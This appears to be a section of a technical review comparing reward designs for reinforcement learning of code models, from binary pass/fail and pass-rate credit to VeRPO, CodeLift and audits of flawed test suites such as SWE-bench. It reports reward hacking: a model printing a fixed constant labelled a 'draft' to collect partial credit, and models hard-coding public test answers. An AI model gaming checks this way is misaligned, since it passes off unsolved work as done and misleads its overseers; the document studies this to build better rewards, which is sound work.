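In RLTF, Liu and colleagues class a timeout as an error, which earns −0.6, while a wrong answer earns −0.3. If the slow program times out, it therefore ranks below the edge-case program, even though only the slow program is correct.

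RLTF also samples new programs from the latest version of the model throughout training, whereas CodeRL learned from programs collected beforehand. The RLTF paper reports the best results at the time on APPS and on MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) excludes from the update any code that the tests never run. If the only test for the fast program were `[-4, -9, -1]`, its `elif` branch would never run, so a pass or a failure would be no evidence about that branch. StepCoder also breaks the writing of a long program into a series of shorter completion tasks, which makes early success more likely. Dou and colleagues report that the two changes together gave better results than earlier systems. They also built a new training set, APPS+, and checked its tests by hand.

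These papers show that reinforcement learning can make a small model's code compile far more often. The evidence that staged rewards improve correctness is much weaker, because each system combined several changes and started from a model that solved very few problems.

### The return to pass or fail

The now-standard binary reward drops CodeRL's intermediate levels, and GRPO does without its baseline program and critic.

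Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Agnostics* to train Qwen3-4B to write Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. Staged rewards ought to be attractive for these languages because they are scarce in the model's training data. The researchers used no KL penalty and no reward for formatting the answer correctly.

Fortran was the hardest case. Before training, only 0.09% of the model's Fortran programs passed, so at most about 3% of groups of 32 would have contained a passing program. Rewards stayed at zero for the first several steps. The prompt included advice on Fortran that a stronger model had written after looking at faulty programs, and this was enough to get training started. Over the whole run, 6.64% of sampled programs passed, and the model's score on a Fortran version of LiveCodeBench rose from about 0 to 15%, even without the advice in the prompt.

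The model also learned to write code that compiles more often, with no separate reward for compiling. In a sample of its OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, perhaps because simpler mistakes had hidden them before. Another language model assigned these labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The first two changes are to be expected, because a program has to compile before it can pass a test.

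### A reward of 0.2 for finishing

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had also tried partial credit. In two runs on Lua, a program that passed every test still earned 1, one that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2, and one that crashed or timed out earned 0. This staged reward is milder than CodeRL's, which gives a wrong answer 0.35 when its values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

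During training, the reward from partial credit grew faster than the reward from full solutions. In many of the sampled answers, the model called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that printed a fixed string, such as "0", without using the problem at all.

The arithmetic makes this a sensible thing for training to find. Suppose a real attempt at a problem passes with probability *p* and crashes with probability *c*. Otherwise it finishes with a wrong answer. Its expected reward is

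*p* + 0.2(1 − *p* − *c*) = 0.2 + 0.8*p* − 0.2*c*

Printing a constant almost never crashes, so it earns a near-certain 0.2. The real attempt does better only if 0.8*p* is greater than 0.2*c*, that is, if

*p* > *c*/4

A policy that crashes on 40% of its attempts at a problem must therefore solve it more than 10% of the time for a real attempt to earn more on average than the constant. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, a real attempt earns an average of 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.16, which is less than the constant's 0.2. If it never solves the problem, the constant earns more on average whenever a real attempt has any risk of crashing.

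The same inequality applies to the advantages in GRPO. If a group mixes real attempts with programs that print a constant, its mean reward lies between the averages of the two kinds, so the constant programs score above the mean, on average, whenever *p* is less than *c*/4. Once every rollout for a problem prints a constant, all the rewards are 0.2 and the group produces no update, so that problem's rewards can't push the policy back towards solving it.

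With a bonus of *b*, the condition becomes *p* > *bc*/(1 − *b*), so lowering the bonus to 0.01 reduces the pass probability a real attempt needs to about *c*/99. The smaller bonus makes a difference only in groups that contain at least one passing program, because Agnostics divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. In a group where nothing passes, the size of *b* cancels out, and a bonus of 0.01 pushes the policy away from crashes and towards constants exactly as hard as a bonus of 0.2.

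The table shows the share of problems fully solved on the first attempt. The Codeforces column covers 105 contest problems held out from training.

| Reward in training | LiveCodeBench in Lua | Codeforces in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| 0.2 for a wrong answer, first run | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| 0.2 for a wrong answer, second run | 20.16% | 15.62% |

The LiveCodeBench difference could partly be chance. Two other pass-or-fail runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.87% and 21.58%, which overlaps with the second partial-credit run. The Codeforces gap is much wider, at nine to eleven percentage points, and the printed constants could explain it. But there are no repeat runs to show how much the Codeforces score normally varies, and 105 problems is a small set.

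Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had similar trouble when they rewarded programs for passing only the public tests. Models tended to hard-code the expected answers, so the researchers settled on a pass-or-fail reward.

By the same arithmetic, CodeRL's reward should have been even easier to exploit. On its scale, a real attempt earns more on average than printing a constant only if 1.3*p* is greater than 0.3 times the probability of a crash plus 0.7 times the probability of a compile error. With *p* near 2%, a 10% crash rate is enough to make the constant score higher. The rest of their training probably protected the early systems. CodeRL and RLTF kept training on reference solutions, and PPOCoder had a KL penalty and rewards for resembling the reference, all of which discourage programs that just print "0". Agnostics had none of these safeguards, and neither do many current GRPO training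 runs, so reusing the old reward values in one of those runs would leave out part of the original design.

### Five rewards compared

The most direct comparison of cheap checks is *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). It trained two diffusion language models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder 7B. Such a model starts from a masked text and fills it in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. The researchers ran the same GRPO-style training with five different rewards:

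- format, which is 1 if software can extract any code from the answer
- syntax, which is 1 if the code parses
- static checking, the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely bugs and poor style without running the code
- similarity, which compares the code's tokens and syntax tree with a reference solution
- semantic, the share of tests passed

The training problems came from AceCode, a dataset with machine-written tests. The table shows results after training on its hard subset, where the models rarely passed any tests. A problem counts as solved only if three sampled programs all pass, a stricter standard than pass@1.

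| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

Static checking did best for DiffuCoder on both benchmarks and was about 9% faster per rollout than running the tests. For Dream-Coder, it came first on HumanEval but was barely better than the test-based reward on LiveCodeBench. DiffuCoder scored half as high on LiveCodeBench with a reward for syntax alone as it did with the test-based reward. The best reward also depended on the training problems. After training on the easy subset, similarity was the best single reward on HumanEval. After training on the medium subset, mixtures of rewards scored highest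 on MBPP and LiveCodeBench.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that when tests rarely pass, static checking is the most reliable of the rewards that don't depend on them. But the format reward, which only checks that an answer contains some code, beat the test-based reward by 11 points for DiffuCoder on HumanEval. The format reward climbed to nearly 1 early in training, which left almost no differences in reward to learn from, so the model trained on it probably stayed close to where it began. Training on the sparse test results may therefore have made DiffuCoder worse, and the other rewards may just have done less damage. The models' scores before reinforcement learning would settle this, but the tables don't include them.

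Each result also comes from a single random seed, and some of the differences look too large for the change in reward. Adding the format reward to the semantic one should have had little effect once nearly every rollout earned it, because a reward that every rollout receives cancels out when the advantage is computed. Yet DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score fell from 14.9% to 8.9%, and Dream-Coder's rose from 3.6% to 8.7%. Some of this may come from the early steps, before the format reward levelled off, but variation between runs is at least as likely an explanation. If runs vary that much, static checking's 0.6-point lead on LiveCodeBench is not evidence that it works better.

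The training curves show that the total reward rose as the researchers added terms to the mixed reward, but nearly all of the increase came from the terms that were easy to earn. The share of tests passed stayed low and noisy. Ouyang and colleagues warn that easy terms can dominate a sum in this way, and suggest weighting terms carefully or phasing them in and out on a schedule.

They also tried making the problems easier without changing the reward. During training, they revealed part of the reference solution and had the model fill in the rest, much as in StepCoder's completion tasks. With a random quarter of the tokens revealed, DiffuCoder trained on test results reached 68.1% on HumanEval and 16.3% on LiveCodeBench, slightly above static checking without hints. More attempts presumably passed, so test results differed between attempts and the model could learn from them without any credit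 for wrong programs. But with half of the tokens revealed at random, the HumanEval score fell back to 54.5%.

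## Controlled comparisons of partial credit and all-or-nothing rewards

Partial credit can also come from the tests themselves. A program that passes eight of a problem's ten tests earns 0.8 under a pass-rate reward and nothing under a binary one. If *s*ₖ is 1 when the program passes test *k* and 0 when it fails, and the problem has *K* tests, the two rewards are

*R*(binary) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*_K

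*R*(pass rate) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_K) / *K*

A program that passes every test earns 1 under both, so the two rewards disagree only about failures.

The argument for partial credit is that it leaves fewer groups with identical rewards, and the model learns nothing from such groups. When Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems with a binary reward in *Beyond Binary*, typically 60% to 70% of groups had identical rewards.

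The argument for all-or-nothing rewards is that they give credit only to programs that pass every test. Suppose a policy has two approaches to a problem with ten tests. A brute-force program always passes eight tests and times out on the other two. A better algorithm passes all ten tests 30% of the time, but the other 70% of the time it contains a bug and passes only two. Under a pass-rate reward, brute force earns 0.8 on average and the better algorithm earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Under an all-or-nothing reward, brute force earns 0 and the better algorithm earns 0.3 on average. Partial credit would therefore train this policy away from the better algorithm, even though it is the only approach that ever solves the problem.

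### The choices behind MiMo and DeepCoder

Two teams that released code models in 2025 disagreed about whether to give partial credit. *MiMo* (2025), the technical report on Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, argues that a model may never earn a binary reward on a hard problem and so cannot learn from it. Xiaomi's developers based their alternative on the International Olympiad in Informatics, where contestants get points for solving parts of a problem. They had several models attempt each problem, grouped the tests by difficulty, measured by the share of programs that passed each one, and assigned each group a score. In the soft version of the reward, every passed test earns an equal part of its group's score. In the strict version, a program earns a group's score only if it passes all the tests in that group and in every easier group.

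The soft and strict versions can give very different rewards to programs with the same pass rate. Suppose six easy tests are worth 0.2 together, two medium tests 0.3 and two hard tests 0.5. A program that fails only the two hard tests earns 0.5 in both versions. A program that fails one easy test and one hard test also passes eight of the ten, but it earns 0.72 in the soft version and 0 in the strict one.

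Luo, Tan and colleagues trained DeepCoder-14B-Preview with an all-or-nothing reward, which the model earned only if its program passed every sampled test within a time limit. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem. A pass-rate reward would have given partial credit for each memorised answer. The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports that, for problems with many tests, the reward used the 15 most challenging. Training on 24,000 filtered problems raised the model's LiveCodeBench score from 53.0% to 60.6%. An all-or-nothing reward can evidently work well on such data, but this result doesn't show whether partial credit would have done worse.

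### The same training with two rewards

Li and colleagues directly compared partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards, which neither of those projects was designed to do. They trained three models, changing only the reward between runs of the same model. The training set combined 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and the test set contained 403 later or held-out problems. Each run lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. They sampled each batch from the current policy and used it for only one update, which rules out side effects from reusing old samples. They used GRPO on all three models and repeated the comparison with RLOO on one.

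| Model and algorithm | Binary, pass@1 | Pass rate, pass@1 | Binary, pass@16 | Pass rate, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

At one attempt, three of the four comparisons are effectively ties, since 0.3 points is about one problem out of 403. Only Qwen3-4B shows a real gap, of about nine problems, in favour of the binary reward. With 16 attempts, the binary reward leads in all four comparisons by 1.7 to 2.3 points. This lead is suggestive but not certain, because the comparisons share a test set and no spread across repeated runs is reported. The results show no sign of the improvement that partial credit was supposed to bring.

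Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model at first learned noticeably faster with the pass-rate reward than with the all-or-nothing reward, but this lead disappeared as training went on. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between failing programs when few programs pass every test. Because the lead fades, a comparison that stops early could make partial credit look better than it is.

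The two rewards also led the DeepSeek model to solve nearly the same problems. On 97% of the training problems, the two trained versions either both found a full solution among their samples or both failed. If partial credit had helped the model solve hard problems that it could not learn to solve with a binary reward, the two versions should have differed on more problems.

Two refinements made no difference. One imitated MiMo by giving harder tests more weight, and scored 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. The other switched from the pass-rate reward to the binary reward after 256 steps, and scored 40.6% and 57.8%. Li and colleagues caution that Xiaomi did not publish every detail of MiMo's reward, so their version is approximate.

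### Which way the updates push

Pass rates often fell between 0 and 1, so the result can't be explained by tests passing and failing together. Among groups whose rewards were not all identical, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in them scored between 0 and 1. Because partial credit gave plenty of signal, Li and colleagues looked at the direction of that signal.

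The researchers took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and chose 392 problems on which none of the 16 rollouts passed every test. For each problem, they obtained a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, and measured the probability that the trained model assigned to it. They then applied one small GRPO update based on the 16 failed programs and measured the probability again. An increase would mean that partial credit had moved the model towards the correct solution.

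The probability of the correct solution hardly changed. When they added a rewritten copy of that solution to the group with a reward of 1, the probability rose clearly, but a rise was to be expected because the added program was a paraphrase of the one they measured. The probe also tracks only one correct solution per problem, so it can miss progress towards a different one. A binary reward produces no update from these groups, so the probe helps explain why partial credit adds so little, but not why it did worse than the binary reward at 16 attempts.

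Updating the model on one program at a time showed that some programs in a group made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled. One problem requires computing a matrix in which each entry is the product of all the other entries, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that divided very large integers passed 84% of the tests before timing out, so it received a high advantage. A second program had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so training made it less likely, although Li and colleagues considered it the more useful starting point.

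The time limit stopped the brute-force program, which they call fundamentally wrong. Its method of dividing an exact product gives the right answer unless an entry is zero, so it looks more like the slow program for the two-largest-numbers problem than the edge-case one. A pass-rate reward therefore also rewards speed, in crude grades that depend on the mix of test sizes.

To find out how common such cases are, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare every failed program with the correct solution. Programs that a small repair might fix counted as helpful. Those that used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic or were too slow counted as harmful. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds, and in 116 of these the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of the 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful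 program had a negative one.

The second figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because one program of each kind out of 16 is enough to count as a conflict, and most mixed groups would meet that standard by chance if pass rates were unrelated to helpfulness. It also depends on the judge and what the judge is shown. Hiding each program's pass rate from DeepSeek-R1 lowered the share to 41.9%, and with GPT-5.4 as the judge it was between 21.5% and 26.6%. The first figure varied less, staying between 28.8% and 37.4% under every judge and set of instructions. In the remaining mixed groups, roughly two-thirds of the total, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one, so the pass rate has some use as a guide to how close a program is to working, though it is a poor one.

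### Correcting for easy tests

Wang and colleagues agree that the plain pass rate can make training worse. They attribute this to the number of easy tests, and their method, VeRPO, reweights the tests to compensate.

Give test *j* a weight *w*ⱼ, and let *ρ*ⱼ be the share of sampled programs that pass it. A program's reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. Averaged over the group, each test contributes *w*ⱼ*ρ*ⱼ, so the advantage of program *i*, without division by the standard deviation, is

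*A*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ(*s*ᵢⱼ − *ρ*ⱼ)

Passing a test adds *w*ⱼ(1 − *ρ*ⱼ) to the advantage and failing it subtracts *w*ⱼ*ρ*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is the test's weight and *ρ*ⱼ is the fraction of programs that pass it. If every test has weight 1 and 95% of programs pass an easy test, passing it adds 0.05 and failing it subtracts 0.95. Suppose a problem has 100 such tests and one hard test that 20% of programs pass. A program that passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones gets an advantage of 0.8 + 90 × 0.05 − 10 × 0.95 = −4.2, so training makes that program less likely even though it passed the hard test.

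Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias and describe it as easy tests inflating the group's mean. But the mean is the same for every program in the group, so the harm must come from easy tests that some programs still fail. Easy tests are common in TACO. On 53% of its problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy before training, meaning that Qwen3-8B passed them over 80% of the time.

VeRPO recomputes the weights for every group:

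*w*ⱼ = exp(−*αρ*ⱼ) / (*N*(*ρ*ⱼ) + *δ*), where *N*(*ρ*ⱼ) = Σₖ exp(−(*ρ*ⱼ − *ρ*ₖ)² / 2*σ*²)

The numerator is larger for harder tests. With *α* = 2, the setting used, it falls from 1 for a test that no program passes to 0.14 for one that every program passes. *N*(*ρ*ⱼ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so a hundred equally easy tests together count about as much as one. The bandwidth *σ* sets how close pass rates must be to count as similar, and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

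An example from Wang and colleagues has 100 easy tests with a pass rate of 0.95 and ten hard ones with a pass rate of 0.2. Each hard test gets a weight of 0.067 and each easy one 0.0015. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, and program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones:

| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.85 |
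| VeRPO's weights | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Giving hard tests extra weight isn't enough to put B ahead, because there are so many easy ones. Only the division by *N* reverses the order. It is less clear that B should be ahead, since it fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes. VeRPO assumes that passing rarely passed tests is better evidence of progress, and that assumption has to be justified by training results.

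VeRPO adds a second advantage, with equal weight, from a binary reward for passing all the tests. A fully correct program therefore receives every test's weight plus the binary reward. In one training version, the model makes up to four attempts and sees the test results after each, and the binary reward shrinks by 5% with every attempt.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,436 TACO problems with about 104 tests each, sampling ten rollouts per problem. With a single attempt in both training and testing, VeRPO scored 1.26 points higher than GRPO with a binary reward, averaged over six benchmarks. With up to four attempts, its average lead was 3.12 points, and its lead on Codeforces problems was 8.83 points. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, averaged 55.86% with VeRPO and 52.33% with GRPO.

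They also removed and replaced parts of the reward in the four-attempt setting:

| Reward in training | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (GRPO) | 43.32 | 30.50 | 31.61 |
| Binary part of VeRPO only | 44.25 | 30.64 | 34.68 |
| Pass rate only | 43.49 | 29.64 | 29.41 |
| Difficulty weights only | 41.55 | 30.28 | 35.23 |
| VeRPO's weights only | 45.18 | 31.14 | 37.62 |
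| VeRPO's weights and binary part | 45.69 | 33.07 | 40.44 |

VeRPO without any partial credit (second row) still beats GRPO by about three points on Codeforces, so a third of full VeRPO's 8.83-point lead comes from something other than partial credit, such as the discount for extra attempts or variation between runs. Partial credit accounts for at most the remaining 5.8 points. Adding either the plain pass rate or the difficulty weights to the binary part of the reward gave Codeforces scores between 35% and 36%, barely above the score with the binary part alone.

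### How far the two papers conflict

Li and colleagues found no reliable gain from using the plain pass rate as a reward. Wang and colleagues also found little benefit: it lowered performance on Codeforces and LiveCodeBench when used alone, and brought little gain when added to a binary reward. The two groups disagree about whether better weights can make partial credit effective, but their experiments on this question tested different things.

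| | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B |
| Training problems | 3,521 from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset | 7,436 from TACO |
| Rollouts per problem | 16 | 10 |
| Attempts per rollout | One | One, or up to four |
| Division by standard deviation | In GRPO, not in RLOO | Not in VeRPO |
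| Test weights | Equal, or fixed before training by difficulty | Recomputed for each group, by difficulty and number of similar tests |
| Binary reward for passing everything | Instead of partial credit, or after it | Together with partial credit |

The reweighted reward that failed for Li and colleagues did not correct for the number of similar tests and was not combined with a binary reward. It most resembles the "difficulty weights only" row, which had only mixed results for Wang and colleagues. The two experiments are most alike in the single-attempt setting, where VeRPO leads by only 1.26 points. VeRPO's larger gains all come from training with repeated attempts, which Li and colleagues did not try.

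The explanations are compatible as well. VeRPO would probably have given the brute-force matrix program less credit, because it timed out on large inputs, which are likely to be tests that few programs pass. But weights based on pass rates don't show whether a failed program needs a small repair or a different algorithm, and Li and colleagues found that the pass rate misses the same distinction.

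### Other comparisons

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports better results with the plain pass rate than with an all-or-nothing reward. Its reasoning model scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench when trained with the pass rate and 59.2 when trained with the binary reward. This 1.8-point gain is somewhat larger than any that Li and colleagues saw on LiveCodeBench at one attempt, where the pass-rate reward ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.0 better, but it comes from one comparison on one benchmark. The paper also cites higher average rewards during training, but that isn't evidence of better programs, because a program's pass rate can never be lower than its binary reward.

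*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an independent replication of VeRPO, although it uses a different task. It trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct to fix reported issues in existing Python repositories, with eight rollouts per issue and 200 training steps. It compared a binary reward with the plain pass rate, fixed MiMo-style difficulty weights, and an adaptation of VeRPO.

Training on the plain pass rate collapsed, with scores staying below the untrained model's for so long that the researchers stopped the run after about 50 steps. Training with the fixed weights ended the same way. Most tests in a repository check that existing features still work, and unmodified code already passes them. The average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for fixing something, and 58.3% of the positive advantage went to changes that left the pass rate unchanged.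 Making such changes was the safest way to earn partial credit, much as printing a constant was safer than solving the problem for the Agnostics model.

Xu and colleagues propose their own correction, CodeLift. It counts tests as one if the same programs pass them, and gives more weight to tests that fewer distinct kinds of program pass. In one pandas issue, a change passed seven of nine tests. It added a warning that three of the tests checked, but got two other required behaviours wrong. Another change passed only six tests but got those two behaviours right. The first change has the higher pass rate, 0.78 to 0.67, but the second scores higher under CodeLift, 0.625 to 0.375. The full method also scores intermediate versions of the code, so a good edit keeps its credit even if a later one spoils it.

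The table gives the share of issues solved at the first attempt on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro. The Verified issues mostly resemble the single-file training tasks, while the Pro issues more often need changes across several files.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26.00 | 12.17 |
| Binary | 34.63 | 16.54 |
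| VeRPO, adapted | 34.45 | 19.50 |
| CodeLift's weights only | 35.83 | 19.88 |
| CodeLift with intermediate scoring | 38.30 | 20.16 |

VeRPO's advantage over a binary reward was three points on Pro but disappeared on Verified. CodeLift's weights gave a similar gain on Pro and 1.2 points on Verified. Two different corrections for redundant tests therefore helped on Pro, the harder benchmark, which fits the pattern Wang and colleagues found on Codeforces. But Xu and colleagues trained each method only once, so their confidence intervals cover the choice of test issues but not the variation between training runs. They also had to adapt VeRPO to a kind of task its designers had excluded, and the top-scoring method was their own.

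They compared CodeLift with a binary reward again, this time using a stronger starting model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and a different set of training issues. CodeLift still scored higher on Pro, but by only 1.0 point with GRPO's advantages and 1.7 points with RLOO's.

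## Audits of tests: how often the reward is given to the wrong program

Whether a reward is all-or-nothing, a pass rate or a weighted sum, it is only as accurate as the tests behind it. A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, such as the edge-case program when no test repeats the largest number. A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. For example, the two-largest-numbers problem doesn't say whether to return a list or a tuple, so a program that returns `(5, 5)` is correct. But Python treats `(5, 5)` and `[5, 5]` as unequal, so a test that compares its output with `[5, 5]` would reject it.

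Under a binary reward, GRPO gives an incorrect program that passes the tests (a false positive) the same advantage as a correct program that passes. A correct program that fails (a false negative) gets a negative advantage if any other program in its group passes, so training favours programs that happen to match details the tests check but the problem doesn't state. If every correct program fails the tests, the rewards are usually all 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

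### From an error rate to a share of the rewards

Suppose 20% of a policy's programs for a problem are correct, and the tests accept 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, 19 of the 20 correct ones pass, and so do 8 of the 80 wrong ones. So 8 of the 27 rewarded programs, or about 30%, are wrong.

In general, if a share *q* of the programs is correct and the tests accept a share *T* of correct programs and *F* of wrong ones, the wrong share of the rewarded programs is

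(1 − *q*)*F* / (*qT* + (1 − *q*)*F*)

With the same tests, this share depends heavily on how often the policy solves the problem:

| Correct programs per 100 | Correct and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Wrong share of rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 9.5 | 67% |
| 20 | 19 | 8 | 30% |
| 60 | 57 | 4 | 7% |

Even so, training pushes in the right direction on average. With 20 correct programs per 100, the mean reward is 0.27. Without division by the standard deviation, a correct program's average advantage is 0.95 − 0.27 = +0.68 and a wrong program's is 0.10 − 0.27 = −0.17. Both are 85% of their values under perfect tests, which are +0.8 and −0.2. This factor is *T* − *F* = 0.95 − 0.10, known as Youden's *J*.

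The eight wrong programs that passed each get +0.73, which the average does not show. These errors largely cancel out if they fall on different programs each time, but if the tests always accept the same wrong program, that program becomes more likely whenever the policy samples it.

### Making better tests for contest problems

Early test suites were small. EvalPlus (2023) expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that this lowered models' pass@k by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on *k*. CodeContests, released with DeepMind's AlphaCode in 2022, added tests by randomly changing the public ones (*Klear-CodeTest*, 2025).

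Random inputs are easy to generate, but they can miss rare cases that expose a bug. The edge-case program fails only when the largest number appears twice. In a list of ten random integers between 1 and 1,000,000, that happens about once in 200,000 lists, so even a thousand such tests would almost certainly miss the bug. *AetherCode* (2025) warns against judging a test suite by its size.

A better measure uses programs known to be correct or incorrect. *CodeContests+* (2025) sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each contest problem, and its evaluation used the 10,166 problems with at least ten of each. The true positive rate (*T* in the formula) is the share of correct submissions that pass, and the true negative rate (1 − *F*) is the share of incorrect ones that fail. A low true positive rate usually means that a test is faulty, and a low true negative rate usually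 means that test cases are missing.

Known correct programs can also expose invalid inputs. If a generator produced the list `[7]` for the toy problem, the slow program would return `[7]` and the fast program would crash. Both are correct for lists of two or more numbers, so their disagreement suggests that the input is invalid.

Other methods start from wrong programs. *CodeHacker* (2026) generates adversarial tests intended to break submitted solutions, and *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) derives tests from faulty code and reports a lower false positive rate. For the toy problem, someone who had seen the edge-case program would immediately add a test using a list with a repeated maximum.

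Ye, Liu and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *Themis* (AAAI 2026). A language model writes one program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules and another that generates typical, extreme and complex inputs. A known correct solution supplies the expected outputs. Between a quarter and a half of the generated tests failed the checks, depending on the model that wrote them. To keep training practical, Ye and colleagues reduced each suite to about 20 tests, choosing those that caught faulty programs written by models of different sizes, along with the longest and shortest inputs.

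Themis aims to catch both false positives and "slow positives", which are correct but inefficient programs that the tests accept. The slow program for the two-largest-numbers problem is a slow positive until somebody adds the list of 100,000 numbers to the tests. Ye and colleagues don't count slow positives separately. Their examples of faulty solutions include needlessly slow algorithms, so their error detection rate seems to cover both wrong and slow code.

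When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the tests, the reduced suites caught 94.7% of the faulty programs, compared with 89.3% for the original tests in TACO. When the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote them, the reduced suites caught only 87.6%. These figures may overstate Themis's performance, because the researchers made the faulty programs for the evaluation by the same method they had used to select tests.

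Ye and colleagues then trained four 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on TACO, using either the original tests or their own. Averaged over LiveCodeBench and the stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP, each model scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher with the new tests. (For Qwen2.5-7B, this uses an average of 53.9, recalculated from its benchmark scores, because the printed average of 56.7 doesn't match them.) These differences are small, and the paper reports no measure of variation between runs.

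Another experiment started from KodCode, a synthetic dataset with weaker tests. After training on 10,000 random KodCode problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score fell from 57.2 to 56.7. Rewards had quickly approached 1, leaving almost no reward differences within groups. Removing problems that were easy or had few tests raised the average to 57.7, and adding Themis tests raised it to 58.8. Ye and colleagues attribute the initial drop to false positives, but problems that were too easy would also have pushed rewards towards 1. The gain from adding Themis tests is better evidence that the tests affected the result.

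When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues rewarded models for passing public tests, the models copied the expected answers. Hiding the tests prevents this, but if a hidden test checks something that the problem statement leaves out, the policy can pass it only by guessing. Contest statements usually specify the output exactly, but reports of bugs in real software rarely do.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

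SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a reported issue and the project's code, and must write a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch is checked with hidden tests from the pull request in which the project's developers fixed the issue. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, not every reasonable alternative.

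OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

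In one task from pylint, a code-checking tool, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue. A patch that fixes the issue with a differently named function fails as soon as the tests load. In a task from the mathematics library sympy, the original pull request fixed three issues and its tests cover all three, but the model sees only one of the issues.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or 16% of all 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

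OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks in July 2026. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers named tests that would accept an incomplete fix as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so the estimate of how often tests accept wrong programs depends heavily on the reviewer. The benchmark's maintainers later repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours.

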